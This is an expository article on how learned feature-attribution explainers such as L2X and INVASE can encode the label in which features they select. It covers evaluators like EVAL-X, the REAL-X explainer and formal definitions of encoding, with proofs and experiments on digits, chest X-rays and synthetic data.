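# Evaluators That Detect Label Encoding in Learned Feature-Attribution Explanations

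## How a learned explainer can pass the label through its choice of features

Feature attribution divides the credit for a single prediction among the input features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review, or the measurements in a patient's record. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual output as a vector with one number per feature. It distinguishes feature attribution from interpretability, which is a property of a whole model, and from explanation in the broad sense, which also includes rules and counterfactuals. Many methods simplify the vector to a binary selection, or mask, in which a 1 reveals a feature and a 0 hides it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as the mask together with the values of the revealed features. The mask is included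 because a value means little unless the reader knows which feature it belongs to. For example, healthy people can have a heart rate above 110, while a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

Older methods that work on any model explain one input at a time. LIME perturbs the input, runs the model on each perturbed copy and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Kernel SHAP uses sampling to estimate Shapley values, a division of credit from game theory. Both need thousands of model evaluations per input, according to Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) in *Learning to Explain*. An amortized explainer is a network trained once, over a whole dataset, to output a selection or attribution. It can then explain any new input in a single forward pass. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024) report in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* that their amortized explainer cut inference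 time by more than 97% compared with traditional model-agnostic methods.

Learning the explainer also risks encoding the label in its choice of features. The selections can then support excellent predictions even when the selected features have nothing to do with the label. Researchers have built evaluators to detect this, chiefly EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, and what these evaluators can rule out depends on how the failure arises in training.

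### The joint objective

The explainers in question consist of two networks. The selector reads the whole input $x$ and outputs a distribution over masks $s$. The predictor receives only the masked input $m(x,s)$, in which a placeholder stands wherever $s$ has a 0, and outputs a distribution over labels. Ideally the selector would find, for each input, the smallest subset $S$ of features for which

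$$F(y \mid x_S) = F(y \mid x),$$

where $F$ is the true distribution of the label $y$ and $x_S$ holds the values in the subset. Nobody has $F(y \mid x_S)$ to hand for all $2^D$ subsets of $D$ features, so the common approach trains a predictor to stand in for it, at the same time as the selector. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the shared objective as

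$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x;\beta)}\Big[\log q_{\text{pred}}\big(y \mid m(x,s);\theta\big) - \lambda R(s)\Big].$$

The first term is the log-likelihood that the predictor gives to the correct label. In the second term, $R(s)$ grows with the number of revealed features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes them.

L2X and INVASE made this design popular. L2X, by Chen and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a hard limit, so the selector reveals at most $k$ features, where the user chooses $k$. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets the number of revealed features vary from input to input. Its selector reveals each feature independently, with a probability it sets for that feature, and every revealed feature adds the same penalty. INVASE also has a third network, but it only steadies the gradients and doesn't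 change the objective for the other two.

The aim was to find values $x_S$ that predict the label, but the predictor conditions on $m(x,s)$, which also contains the mask. As Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) note in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, anyone can recover the mask exactly from the masked input, because each hidden feature leaves a visible gap. L2X is meant to maximize the mutual information between the label and the revealed features, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But its training objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the pair of mask and values. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe the same problem in terms of losses: the intended loss conditions on the revealed values, but the training loss conditions on the masked vector,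 and for a broad class of problems the two have different minimizers.

### How the two networks settle on a code

Suppose that, early in training on digit classification, the selector reveals one particular corner pixel slightly more often for sevens than for other digits. Some accidental correlation of this kind is almost certain to exist, because the selector reads the full image. The predictor is trained to raise the likelihood of the label, so it learns to give more probability to seven whenever that pixel is revealed. Revealing the pixel for a seven then improves the prediction, whatever the pixel's value, so the selector learns to do it more consistently. Each model's updates strengthen the other's reliance on this signal, while the penalty removes any revealed features that the signal doesn't need. If this process runs to its end, the selector does all the classifying and the predictor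 only maps masks to digits.

Puli and colleagues give the example of explaining which vital signs separate bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. An explainer computes the probability of pneumonia from the full record, then reveals the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if it is not. Anyone who knows this rule can recover the diagnosis as accurately as from the full record. But a doctor reading the explanation would see only the patient's height or hair colour, and would not learn which vital signs separate the two illnesses.

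Researchers working on text had met this failure earlier and called it degeneration. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a code in which the selector reveals only a comma from the document when the class is 0 and only a full stop when it is 1. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds that the problem gets worse when the selecting network contains its own classifier, because once that classifier is accurate, the network only has to encode the classifier's output in the words it selects. Ellinson and colleagues credit Jethani and colleagues with first identifying leakage in jointly trained selectors and predictors. That seems too generous given the 2019 papers, though Jethani and colleagues' 2021 paper does prove that the objective rewards this kind of code.

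### One feature is enough

The central proof, Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues, shows that the optimum of the joint objective reveals at most one feature per input. It assumes that the label is a deterministic function of the input, that there are no more classes than features ($K \le D$), and that the penalty rises with every additional feature.

The argument counts masks. A mask over $D$ features with at most $j$ ones can take

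$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{D}{i}$$

different values, and a code for $K$ classes needs $K$ of them. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes and images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With no pixel revealed there is one possible mask, which cannot distinguish anything. With at most one pixel revealed there are 1 + 784 = 785 masks, far more than the ten that the digits require. So a selector that recognizes the digit and a predictor that knows the code can together predict perfectly. For a deterministic label the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, and the code reaches zero at the price of one pixel or less. An explainer that reveals twenty informative strokes of the digit can at best tie on the first term, and it pays for twenty pixels on the second. The code therefore wins at any positive $\lambda$, and tuning $\lambda$ does not help.

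The objective also fails when labels are noisy. Lemma 3, a companion result, shows that masks can encode whole probability vectors instead of classes. The 785 masks provide about 78 for each digit, enough to encode many levels of confidence, and allowing a second pixel raises the total to 307,721. Inputs with more features allow a finer code.

The optimum described by the lemmas is a threat only if training gets near it, as it did on MNIST. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X with limits from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest limit whose accuracy stayed within 5% of a network trained on full images, which scored 97.8%. A limit of one pixel was enough, with the L2X predictor classifying the ten digits at 96.0% accuracy. They also built a second joint explainer, BASE-X, as a control. It marked ones and sevens by revealing a few pixels or none, so even a blank mask can encode a label.

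Other runs show less sign of encoding the label. Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a sentiment classifier by picking ten words from each film review, then asked crowd workers to judge the sentiment from those words alone. The workers agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews. They had never been trained on the selector's habits, so most of those words must have carried sentiment by themselves. On MNIST, INVASE seems to have optimized poorly and revealed much the same pixels for every digit. Joint training permits and rewards encoding, but each run has to be checked for it, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't show whether it occurred.

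### Features that only decide which other features count

A second failure is harder to spot because every revealed feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues illustrate it with patients who arrive at hospital with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin is a control-flow feature, meaning that it decides which other features determine the label. An explainer can reveal the cardiac image for one group and the X-ray for the other without ever revealing troponin. The predictions are just as accurate, because revealing a cardiac image already implies that troponin was abnormal. A reader of the explanations would conclude that troponin plays no part.

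Lemma 2 generalizes the case to labels that come from a decision tree whose leaves each use a different subset of features. The proof compares a selector that reveals every feature along the path through the tree with one that reveals only the features at the leaf. Both allow equally good predictions, because the subset of features at a leaf identifies that leaf. The second selector reveals fewer features, so it scores better under the objective.

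Puli and colleagues use a toy problem with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label matches $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, in each case with probability 0.9. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ per revealed feature. Revealing $c$ and the bit it selects gives an expected log-likelihood of $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx -0.325$ and a penalty of $2\lambda$. Revealing only the selected bit gives the same likelihood with a penalty of $\lambda$. The explainer could also work out the more probable label, then reveal nothing if it is 1 and one arbitrary bit if it is 0. This option, which the proof of Lemma 2 does not consider, gives the same likelihood again with an average penalty of $\lambda/2$. The arbitrary bit could even be $c$, chosen for reasons unrelated to its real role. So dropping the control-flow feature is probably best seen as a first step in reducing the penalty, on the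 way to the full code of Lemmas 1 and 3. Training may or may not stop at that step.

In practice, joint explainers often omit the deciding feature for only some inputs. Jethani and colleagues tested them on synthetic data with eleven normally distributed features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others generate the label. Taken strictly, Lemma 2 implies that a joint explainer should never select the eleventh feature. L2X selected it for between 24% and 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for between 38% and 47%. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimization in INVASE and, in L2X, to a limit $k$ on the number of selected features that was large enough to leave room for an extra one. The omissions did not visibly reduce accuracy. On the first dataset, INVASE had the highest accuracy of the four explainers compared, 71.3%, while omitting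 the deciding feature for more than half of inputs.

Ellinson and colleagues offer a better account of these middling rates. Their theorem drops the requirement that each leaf use a different subset, and covers any feature that affects the label only through the region in which its value falls. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above it. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and reveal it on every cold one. The predictor can then infer that a day is warm because the temperature is missing, so the selector needs one fewer feature on warm days. A joint explainer can therefore score better than the honest solution while hiding such a feature at least as often as its most probable region occurs, which is half the time for a feature split evenly by its sign. In their own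 runs on the same kind of data, INVASE identified the deciding feature for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the half-hidden solution, but INVASE came very close to it. INVASE missed few other relevant features. When Ellinson and colleagues restored the deciding feature by hand, the share of relevant features that INVASE found rose from between 83% and 90% to above 99% on all three datasets.

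### Explaining the data and explaining a model

So far, $F$ has stood for the process that produced the data, and an explanation has described the world, for example by showing which measurements bear on whether a patient survives. The same method can instead show which measurements a trained network's output depends on. Only the source of the labels changes. Chen and colleagues, who wanted to explain models, drew the labels from the output distribution of the network under study. Jethani and colleagues allow $F(y \mid x)$ to be either the population distribution or a trained model.

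The mathematics is the same for explaining data and explaining a model, because the lemmas require only that $F$ give a conditional distribution of labels given inputs. If anything, Lemma 1 fits models better. It assumes that the input determines the label, which is only roughly true of real diagnoses because they are noisy. An ordinary classifier's top class is a deterministic function of the input by construction, so explanations of its decisions meet the conditions under which one feature suffices.

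The predictor's accuracy cannot validate the explanations in either case, because the predictor has learned the code. The original model, trained on full inputs, has not learned it, but masked inputs differ from anything in its training data, so its predictions on them are hard to trust. A new network trained on the explainer's masked inputs would learn the code again. An evaluator must therefore predict the label from any subset of values it receives, and must never be trained on the selector's masks. When Jethani and colleagues used such an evaluator to score the one-pixel explanations of MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

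## EVAL-X: scoring selections with a model trained on random feature subsets

Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X in 2021, in the same paper that proved that joint explainers can encode the label. EVAL-X is a single network that predicts the label from masked inputs, as an explainer's own predictor does. But its training masks are generated at random, independently of the input and the label, instead of by a selector, so the network can't learn to read the label from the choice of mask.

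Jethani came to the problem through medicine. *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a network that used an electrocardiogram to estimate how well a patient's heart pumps blood. Jethani had heard that physicians could not make this estimate from an electrocardiogram alone, so nobody could tell by looking whether an explanation marked the right part of the trace, and any check had to come from the data.

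### Training and using the evaluator

Each training step takes a batch of labelled examples and draws a fresh mask $r$ for every one of them. Each feature stays visible with probability 0.5, independently of the other features, the input and the label. The network receives the masked input $m(x,r)$ and outputs a probability for each label. Gradient ascent then adjusts the network's parameters $\eta$ to raise the average log-probability of the correct labels, and the steps repeat until training converges. The objective is

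$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\;\mathbb{E}_{r_i\sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_{\text{eval-x}}(y \mid m(x,r);\eta)\big].$$

After training, the network's parameters stay fixed. To score an explainer, the user runs its selector on held-out inputs, masks each input according to the selection, and feeds the masked inputs to the network. One network can score any number of explainers on the same dataset.

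Jethani and colleagues report EVAL-X's accuracy (eACC) and the area under its ROC curve (eAUROC). For two classes, eAUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They compare these scores with the accuracy (ACC) and AUROC of the explainer's own predictor on the same selections. If the explainer's predictor does well and EVAL-X does badly, the predictor was probably using something other than the revealed values.

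The threshold for treating a drop as a sign of encoding is a convention. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), which applies EVAL-X to text, sets it at 10%.

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a popular earlier test, trains a new network on the explainer's masked inputs. According to Jethani's account, that network learns any encoding of the label in the masks, so the explanation scores well. EVAL-X receives inputs with placeholders throughout its training, but never the selector's masks.

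### Why the masks must be independent of the input

A network trained on masks from the selector that reveals one corner pixel for sevens would learn to predict "seven" whatever the pixel's value. In general, training on a selector's masks pushes a network toward $F(y \mid x_S, s)$, the distribution of the label given both the revealed values and the fact that the selector revealed them. A random mask is as likely to fall on a three as on a seven, so only the pixel's value can help with the prediction, and the best the network can do is $F(y \mid x_S)$.

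The proof in Jethani and colleagues' appendix takes a few lines. Because $r$ is independent of $x$ and $y$, the order of the two expectations can change. Each of the $2^D$ masks over $D$ features has the same probability, so the objective becomes a plain average over subsets $R$ of the features:

$$\frac{1}{2^D}\sum_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log q_{\text{eval-x}}(y \mid x_R;\eta)\big].$$

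Within each term the subset is fixed, so the mask is a constant and tells the network nothing about the label. Each term is then an ordinary prediction problem, and a standard identity gives its solution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_R)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_R)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid x_R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_R)\big)\big].$$

The first part does not depend on the network. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the term is largest when $q(y \mid x_R) = F(y \mid x_R)$. Because the network's input shows which features are masked, the network can in principle compute a different function for each subset, which allows all $2^D$ terms to reach their maximum together.

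Any distribution that ignores the input and gives every subset some weight would have the same optimum as including each feature with probability 0.5. The weights matter once the network falls short of the optimum, as a real one will, because training can sample only a tiny fraction of the $2^{784}$ possible masks for an MNIST image. With eleven features, a direct check is feasible, and Jethani and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets for comparison.

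The switch example shows how the ideal evaluator scores the failures of joint training. In that example, the label matches $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, in each case with probability 0.9. Given only $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$, because $c = 0$ half of the time and $a$ is then irrelevant. The same holds for $b$. Given only $c$, or an empty mask, the probability is 0.5. These values give the following scores for three selectors that score equally well under a jointly trained predictor.

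| What the selector reveals | Log-likelihood, joint predictor | Log-likelihood, ideal EVAL-X | eACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit it selects | −0.325 | −0.325 | 90% |
| Only the selected bit | −0.325 | −0.441 | 90% |
| Only $c$ if the likelier label is 0, nothing if it is 1 | −0.325 | −0.693 | 50% |

The outright code falls to chance level. Leaving out the control-flow feature also lowers the log-likelihood, but it does not change eACC, because a probability of 0.7 leads to the same prediction as a probability of 0.9. The eAUROC does not change either, since it depends only on how the network ranks examples. Both metrics are therefore less sensitive than the likelihood that EVAL-X maximizes in training, and they can completely miss an omitted control-flow feature.

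### REAL-X and BASE-X

The same training procedure can also produce an explainer. REAL-X, from the same 2021 paper, has a selector and a predictor like L2X and INVASE, but its predictor learns from random masks, exactly as the EVAL-X network does. The selector then solves

$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_i\sim \text{Bernoulli}(f_\beta(x)_i)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s);\theta) - \lambda \|s\|_0\big],$$

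where $f_\beta(x)_i$ is the probability of revealing feature $i$ and $\|s\|_0$ counts the revealed features. The formula is nearly the joint objective of L2X and INVASE, except that the maximization runs over the selector's parameters $\beta$ alone. If the selector starts to reveal a corner pixel for sevens, the predictor does not learn to answer "seven", and the selector gains nothing by continuing. Jethani's account describes training the predictor first and the selector afterwards. What blocks the feedback loop, though, is that the predictor never trains on the selector's masks.

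Gradients cannot pass through the discrete step of drawing a mask, so REAL-X optimizes the selector with an existing technique called REBAR. REBAR starts with a gradient estimate that is correct on average but very noisy, computed from only the sampled masks and the log-likelihoods they produce. It then draws a continuous approximation of each mask, whose entries can lie between 0 and 1, and uses it to cancel much of the noise. The penalty can be differentiated directly because the expected number of revealed features is the sum of the selector's probabilities.

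BASE-X is the control for this design. It optimizes the selector the same way REAL-X does but trains the predictor jointly with it, on the selector's own masks. Comparing REAL-X with only L2X and INVASE could not isolate the effect of random-mask training, because they also differ from REAL-X in other ways, such as L2X's fixed limit on the number of features. Any difference between BASE-X and REAL-X can more safely be attributed to how the predictor is trained.

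These experiments give REAL-X an advantage because its selector maximizes the output of a predictor with the same training objective as EVAL-X. It therefore comes close to optimizing the score used in the comparison, while the other three explainers optimize something else. This partly explains why REAL-X does best under EVAL-X. The drop in the other explainers' scores and the results on other measures are more informative.

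### Synthetic data with a known control-flow feature

Synthetic data make it possible to check explanations without an evaluator, because the experimenter knows which features generated each label. In Jethani and colleagues' eleven-feature datasets, every correct explanation must include the eleventh feature, whose sign determines which of the others matter. REAL-X selected it for 100% of inputs, compared with the 24% to 62% already reported for the joint explainers.

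The differences in eAUROC were much smaller, and the switch example suggests why. When the eleventh feature is hidden, EVAL-X has to average over both possible signs. This pulls its probabilities toward the middle but leaves most examples in nearly the same order, and eAUROC depends only on that order. Someone who saw only the eAUROC scores could have missed that three of the four explainers regularly left out the one feature that matters for every input.

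Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, with 20 runs on each dataset. In one dataset, the label depends on the product $X_1X_2$ when $X_{11} < 0$ and on $X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2$ otherwise. REAL-X again identified the eleventh feature every time. On the three datasets with a control-flow feature, it found 98%, 88% and 91% of the relevant features, and 15%, 9% and 4% of the features it selected were irrelevant. The relevant features it missed were all ones that determine the label within a branch. INVASE, by contrast, missed the eleventh feature about half of the time and very little else.

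The likely cause, according to Ellinson and colleagues, is that a predictor trained on random subsets has to predict well from every possible subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A jointly trained predictor only has to handle the subsets its selector produces. The difficulty seems to grow when features are correlated. On credit card data with strongly correlated payment histories and artificially generated labels, REAL-X found between 48% and 79% of the relevant features on the three control-flow tasks. INVASE found between 58% and 80%, so REAL-X had no overall advantage. In predicting which customers had actually defaulted, REAL-X had an AUROC of 0.756 and INVASE had 0.771.

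REAL-X took 76 seconds to train on 10,000 synthetic examples and explain another 10,000. INVASE took 79 minutes, and L2X took three seconds.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no list of correct pixels, so the evaluation depends more on EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues set each explainer's limit or penalty by the rule already described for L2X, keeping the fewest pixels that reduce accuracy by no more than 5%. Encoding the label in the selection is advantageous when explainers are pushed to use so few pixels.

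| Explainer | Accuracy, own predictor | eACC | AUROC, own predictor | eAUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 0.996 | 0.899 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 0.998 | 0.561 |

Ranking the explainers by their own accuracy would put L2X first, but its eACC is about what a network would achieve by answering "one" for every image, since roughly 11% of MNIST digits are ones. A single pixel gives the evaluator almost no information beyond how common each digit is.

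REAL-X and BASE-X give the cleanest comparison in the table. Their own predictors score within one percentage point of each other, but under EVAL-X, BASE-X drops 36 points and REAL-X drops 7. The images are consistent with these scores, since REAL-X marks pixels along the whole stroke or in places that separate one digit from another, while BASE-X reveals few or no pixels for ones and sevens.

REAL-X loses 7 points, but in theory it should lose nothing. Its predictor and the EVAL-X network have the same objective and therefore the same optimum. The two networks must differ in their errors, and REAL-X's selector trains against only its own predictor. The selector probably learns to favour masks on which that predictor happens to do well, and some of this advantage disappears when EVAL-X scores the selections. REAL-X passes by the 10% convention, though Puli and colleagues later found that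 its selections can also encode the label.

INVASE's result is harder to interpret. Its eACC is 43 points below its own accuracy, which looks like heavy encoding, even though it revealed much the same pixels for every digit. If the mask never changed, it could not carry any information about the label, and the ideal evaluator would predict as well as INVASE's own predictor. So either small variations in the mask encoded the label, or the evaluator predicted poorly from this set of pixels, which random masks would almost never reveal. The drop in eACC alone is not enough to tell which.

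Ellinson and colleagues offer some later support for REAL-X on the same kind of images. They trained several methods to tell threes from eights and displayed the four most important patches, each three pixels square. The left arcs distinguish an eight from a three. Only REAL-X and their own explainer, Hide&Seek, marked these arcs consistently, although every method classified at least 99.1% of the digits correctly.

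### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

The medical experiment concerned cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose it by comparing the heart's greatest width with the chest cavity's and by examining the heart's outline, so a good explanation should mark the edges of the heart and chest cavity. Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 images, 2,776 with cardiomegaly and the rest normal, from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained on 5,000 images and tested on 300. The selectors selected blocks of pixels instead of single pixels.

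| Explainer | Accuracy, own predictor | eACC | AUROC, own predictor | eAUROC | Mean rank by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 0.838 | 0.777 | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 0.818 | 0.595 | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 0.819 | 0.548 | 2.85 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.848 | 0.581 | 3.57 |

A network that saw the full images reached 78.0%. The explainers' own accuracies are practically identical, since the gap between 74.3% and 75.0% is two of the 300 test images. Under EVAL-X, the three joint explainers fall to about chance for two almost equally common classes. The differences among those three are too small to mean much, because the sampling error on 300 images is about three percentage points. REAL-X's lead of at least 16 points far exceeds this error.

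Two expert radiologists then reviewed the selections of all four explainers, shown in random order, for 50 X-rays chosen at random from the test set. For each X-ray, they judged which selections provided enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly and ranked the four, with ties allowed. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, so they placed it first, alone or tied, almost every time.

The radiologists' ranking is valuable because it does not depend on EVAL-X, and it separated the joint explainers more clearly than EVAL-X did. L2X had the highest eACC of the three, but the radiologists ranked it last. However, they judged whether the selections looked sufficient for a diagnosis, not whether the selections encoded one. A selector could outline the heart when it is enlarged and the chest wall when it is not. Each image would look reasonable to a doctor who saw it alone, but the choice of outline would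 still reveal the diagnosis. The ranking is good evidence that REAL-X marked medically relevant regions, but encoding still has to be tested with EVAL-X.

### Surrogates and baselines in current work

These experiments date from 2021 and come from the paper that introduced both the evaluator and the explainer that performed best. Since then, training on random masks has spread more widely than its use for testing explainers.

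Jethani and colleagues pointed out that EVAL-X is a function of feature subsets, which is what calculating Shapley values requires. A feature's Shapley value depends on how the prediction changes when the feature joins each possible subset of the others, so calculating it requires a model that can handle missing features. Researchers now call such a model a surrogate. *InstaSHAP* (2025), on additive models that yield Shapley values instantly, trains a masked surrogate with either squared error or KL divergence as the loss. Other methods fill in the hidden features with a separate generative model. When a surrogate helps produce the attributions, it cannot also serve as an independent check on them.

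REAL-X has become a standard baseline, but papers that include it often don't score it with EVAL-X. In their main experiments, Ellinson and colleagues compare selections with the known relevant features where these exist, and otherwise report the accuracy of each method's own predictor. Pan and colleagues don't compare their amortized explainer with REAL-X, and they also don't use an evaluator trained on random masks. They hide features in order of importance and measure how the original classifier's accuracy changes, and they check whether the highlighted patches fall on the labelled object. Their explainer isn't trained alongside a predictor that could learn to read labels encoded in its selections, but the original classifier still has to handle masked images that it wasn't trained on.

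*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) presents P2P, a joint explainer that reveals whole regions of an image instead of separate pixels, and compares it with REAL-X on everyday photographs. P2P's classifier was more accurate on three of the four datasets: 94.5% against 90.4% on CIFAR-10, 89.5% against 84.0% on a ten-class subset of COCO, and 94.4% against 89.3% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, REAL-X was slightly more accurate, at 69.1% against 68.7%. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest that REAL-X does worse because its frozen classifier learned from random masks and cannot adapt to the structured masks the selector produces.

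That may well be right, but adapting to the selector's masks is also how a joint predictor learns a code. Higher accuracy could mean that P2P's classifier makes better use of the revealed regions, or that it also infers the class from which regions were chosen. Their faithfulness test cannot distinguish these explanations. It adds the revealed pixels to a black image in order of importance and records how soon each method's own classifier returns to its original prediction, so a code shared by the selector and classifier would pass. Stronger evidence comes from the COCO subset, where 47% of the area that P2P revealed lay on the object in question, compared with 33% for REAL-X and 25% for random selection. This makes a crude code unlikely, though a selector could still signal the class by which part of the object it reveals.

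In the same paper, Vandenhirtz and Vogt also hid 80% of each CIFAR-10 image with an evenly spaced grid that took no account of the content, and a classifier still reached 94.6% accuracy, against 95.8% with full images. Such a grid encodes nothing about the label and explains nothing about which parts of the image matter, but it would probably still score well under EVAL-X because the remaining pixels show most of the picture.

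## Definitions of encoding and leakage

A predictor trained on a selector's masks approaches $F(y \mid x_S, s)$, while EVAL-X approaches $F(y \mid x_S)$. These distributions are the same for some selectors, which means the mask $s$ adds no information about the label beyond $x_S$. They differ for the codes described so far. Researchers had recognized such codes case by case, which was not enough to prove anything about an evaluator. In 2024, Puli and colleagues used this difference to define encoding.

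### Encoding as conditional dependence

For a subset $S$ of the features, let $E_S$ equal 1 if the explainer selects exactly $S$ for an input, and 0 if it selects anything else. An explanation that consists of the subset $S$ and the values $a$ gives the reader two facts: the features in $S$ have the values $a$, and the explainer selected $S$. The label distribution given the explanation is therefore $F(y \mid x_S = a, E_S = 1)$. An explainer encodes if, with positive probability, it produces an explanation $(S, a)$ for which

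$$y \not\perp E_S \mid x_S = a.$$

Among all inputs that share the values $a$, including those for which the explainer selected a subset other than $S$, the label depends statistically on whether it selected $S$.

Lemma 1 of the same paper splits this dependence into two conditions, which must hold together for a set of explanations with positive probability:

- The revealed values do not settle the selection: $F(E_S = 1 \mid x_S = a) < 1$.
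- The selection adds information about the label: $F(y \mid x_S = a, E_S = 1) \neq F(y \mid x_S = a, E_S = 0)$.

If the values determine the selection, the selection adds no information beyond them. An explainer that selects the same subset for every input never encodes, because $E_S$ is then constant. This is true even if the subset is useless, as when an explanation of a diagnosis reveals only hair colour for every patient.

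When an explainer does not encode, $F(y \mid x_S = a, E_S = 1) = F(y \mid x_S = a)$ for essentially every explanation it produces, so these explanations provide no information about the label beyond the visible values.

### The switch example in full

The table lists the eight equally likely inputs of the switch example, in which $c$ decides whether the label follows $a$ or $b$. The last column lists what a selector reveals if it shows only the bit that the label follows.

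| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Probability that the label is 1 | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | $b = 0$ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | $a = 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | $b = 1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | $a = 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | $b = 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | $a = 1$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | $b = 1$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | $a = 1$ |

Suppose the explanation is $a = 1$. Given only this value, label 1 has probability 0.7, as before. The selector reveals $a$ for only two of the four inputs with $a = 1$, those with $c = 1$, and label 1 has probability 0.9 for both. For the other two, its probability averages 0.5. So given $a = 1$, the selector reveals $a$ with probability one half, and knowing whether it does changes the label's distribution. Both conditions of Lemma 1 therefore hold, and by symmetry they also hold for the explanations $a = 0$, $b = 0$ and $b = 1$.

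A selector that reveals $c$ together with the relevant bit does not encode. A reader who sees $c = 1$ already knows that the selector chose $a$ and $c$, so the selection gives no further information. A mixed selector, which reveals only $a$ if $c = 1$ but both $b$ and $c$ if $c = 0$, encodes in half of its explanations. It counts as encoding because the definition requires only that encoding occur with positive probability.

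When $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, changing $c$ from 0 to 1 changes the explanation from $b = 1$ to $a = 0$ and lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.9 to 0.1. A reader who only ever sees $a$ and $b$ cannot account for these changes, because both bits stay the same.

The example also shows why the definition conditions on the revealed values. The selector's mask reveals $c$ exactly, but $c$ alone does not help predict the label, which equals 1 with probability 1/2 for either value of $c$. A test that predicts labels from masks alone would therefore miss the encoding. The same test could also raise a false alarm. Suppose a selector reveals only troponin for chest-pain patients whose troponin is normal, and troponin plus the cardiac image for the rest. Its masks would help predict death, because patients with abnormal troponin are at greater risk. But every explanation shows the troponin value, which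 determines the mask, so the mask adds no information and this selector does not encode.

### Position-based, prediction-based and marginal encoding

Puli and colleagues sort the known examples into three types and give conditions under which each one meets the definition.

In position-based encoding, the location of the selected features reveals the label, and their values are irrelevant. Suppose the top-left corner of every picture in a collection of cat and dog pictures is background. An explainer selects the first corner pixel if the picture shows a dog and the second if it shows a cat. The value of the first pixel is independent of the label, so the probability of a dog given that value alone is the share of dogs in the collection. The probability is 1 given that the explainer selected that pixel. The one-pixel explanations of MNIST and the choice between a patient's height and hair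 colour are also position-based encodings.

Prediction-based encoding is harder to notice because the revealed features look relevant. The explainer first predicts the label from the whole input, then reveals the feature that most strongly suggests that label on its own. Puli and colleagues take the idea from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* and illustrate it with film reviews built from two templates. In one, the reviewer had a terrible day and the film was either good or not great. In the other, the day was not great and the film was either not great or terrible. "Terrible" generally signals a negative review more strongly than "not great". So when the day was terrible and the film not great, the explainer predicts a negative label from "not great" but reveals "terrible", which describes the day.

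Three of the four possible reviews have "terrible" as the fourth word, and two of those three are negative. If the four reviews are equally common, the word alone gives a 2/3 probability that the review is negative. But the explainer reveals the word only when the review is negative, so seeing it selected raises the probability to 1. Not every selector of this kind has to encode. The proof assumes, among other things, that the revealed value does not determine which feature the explainer selects.

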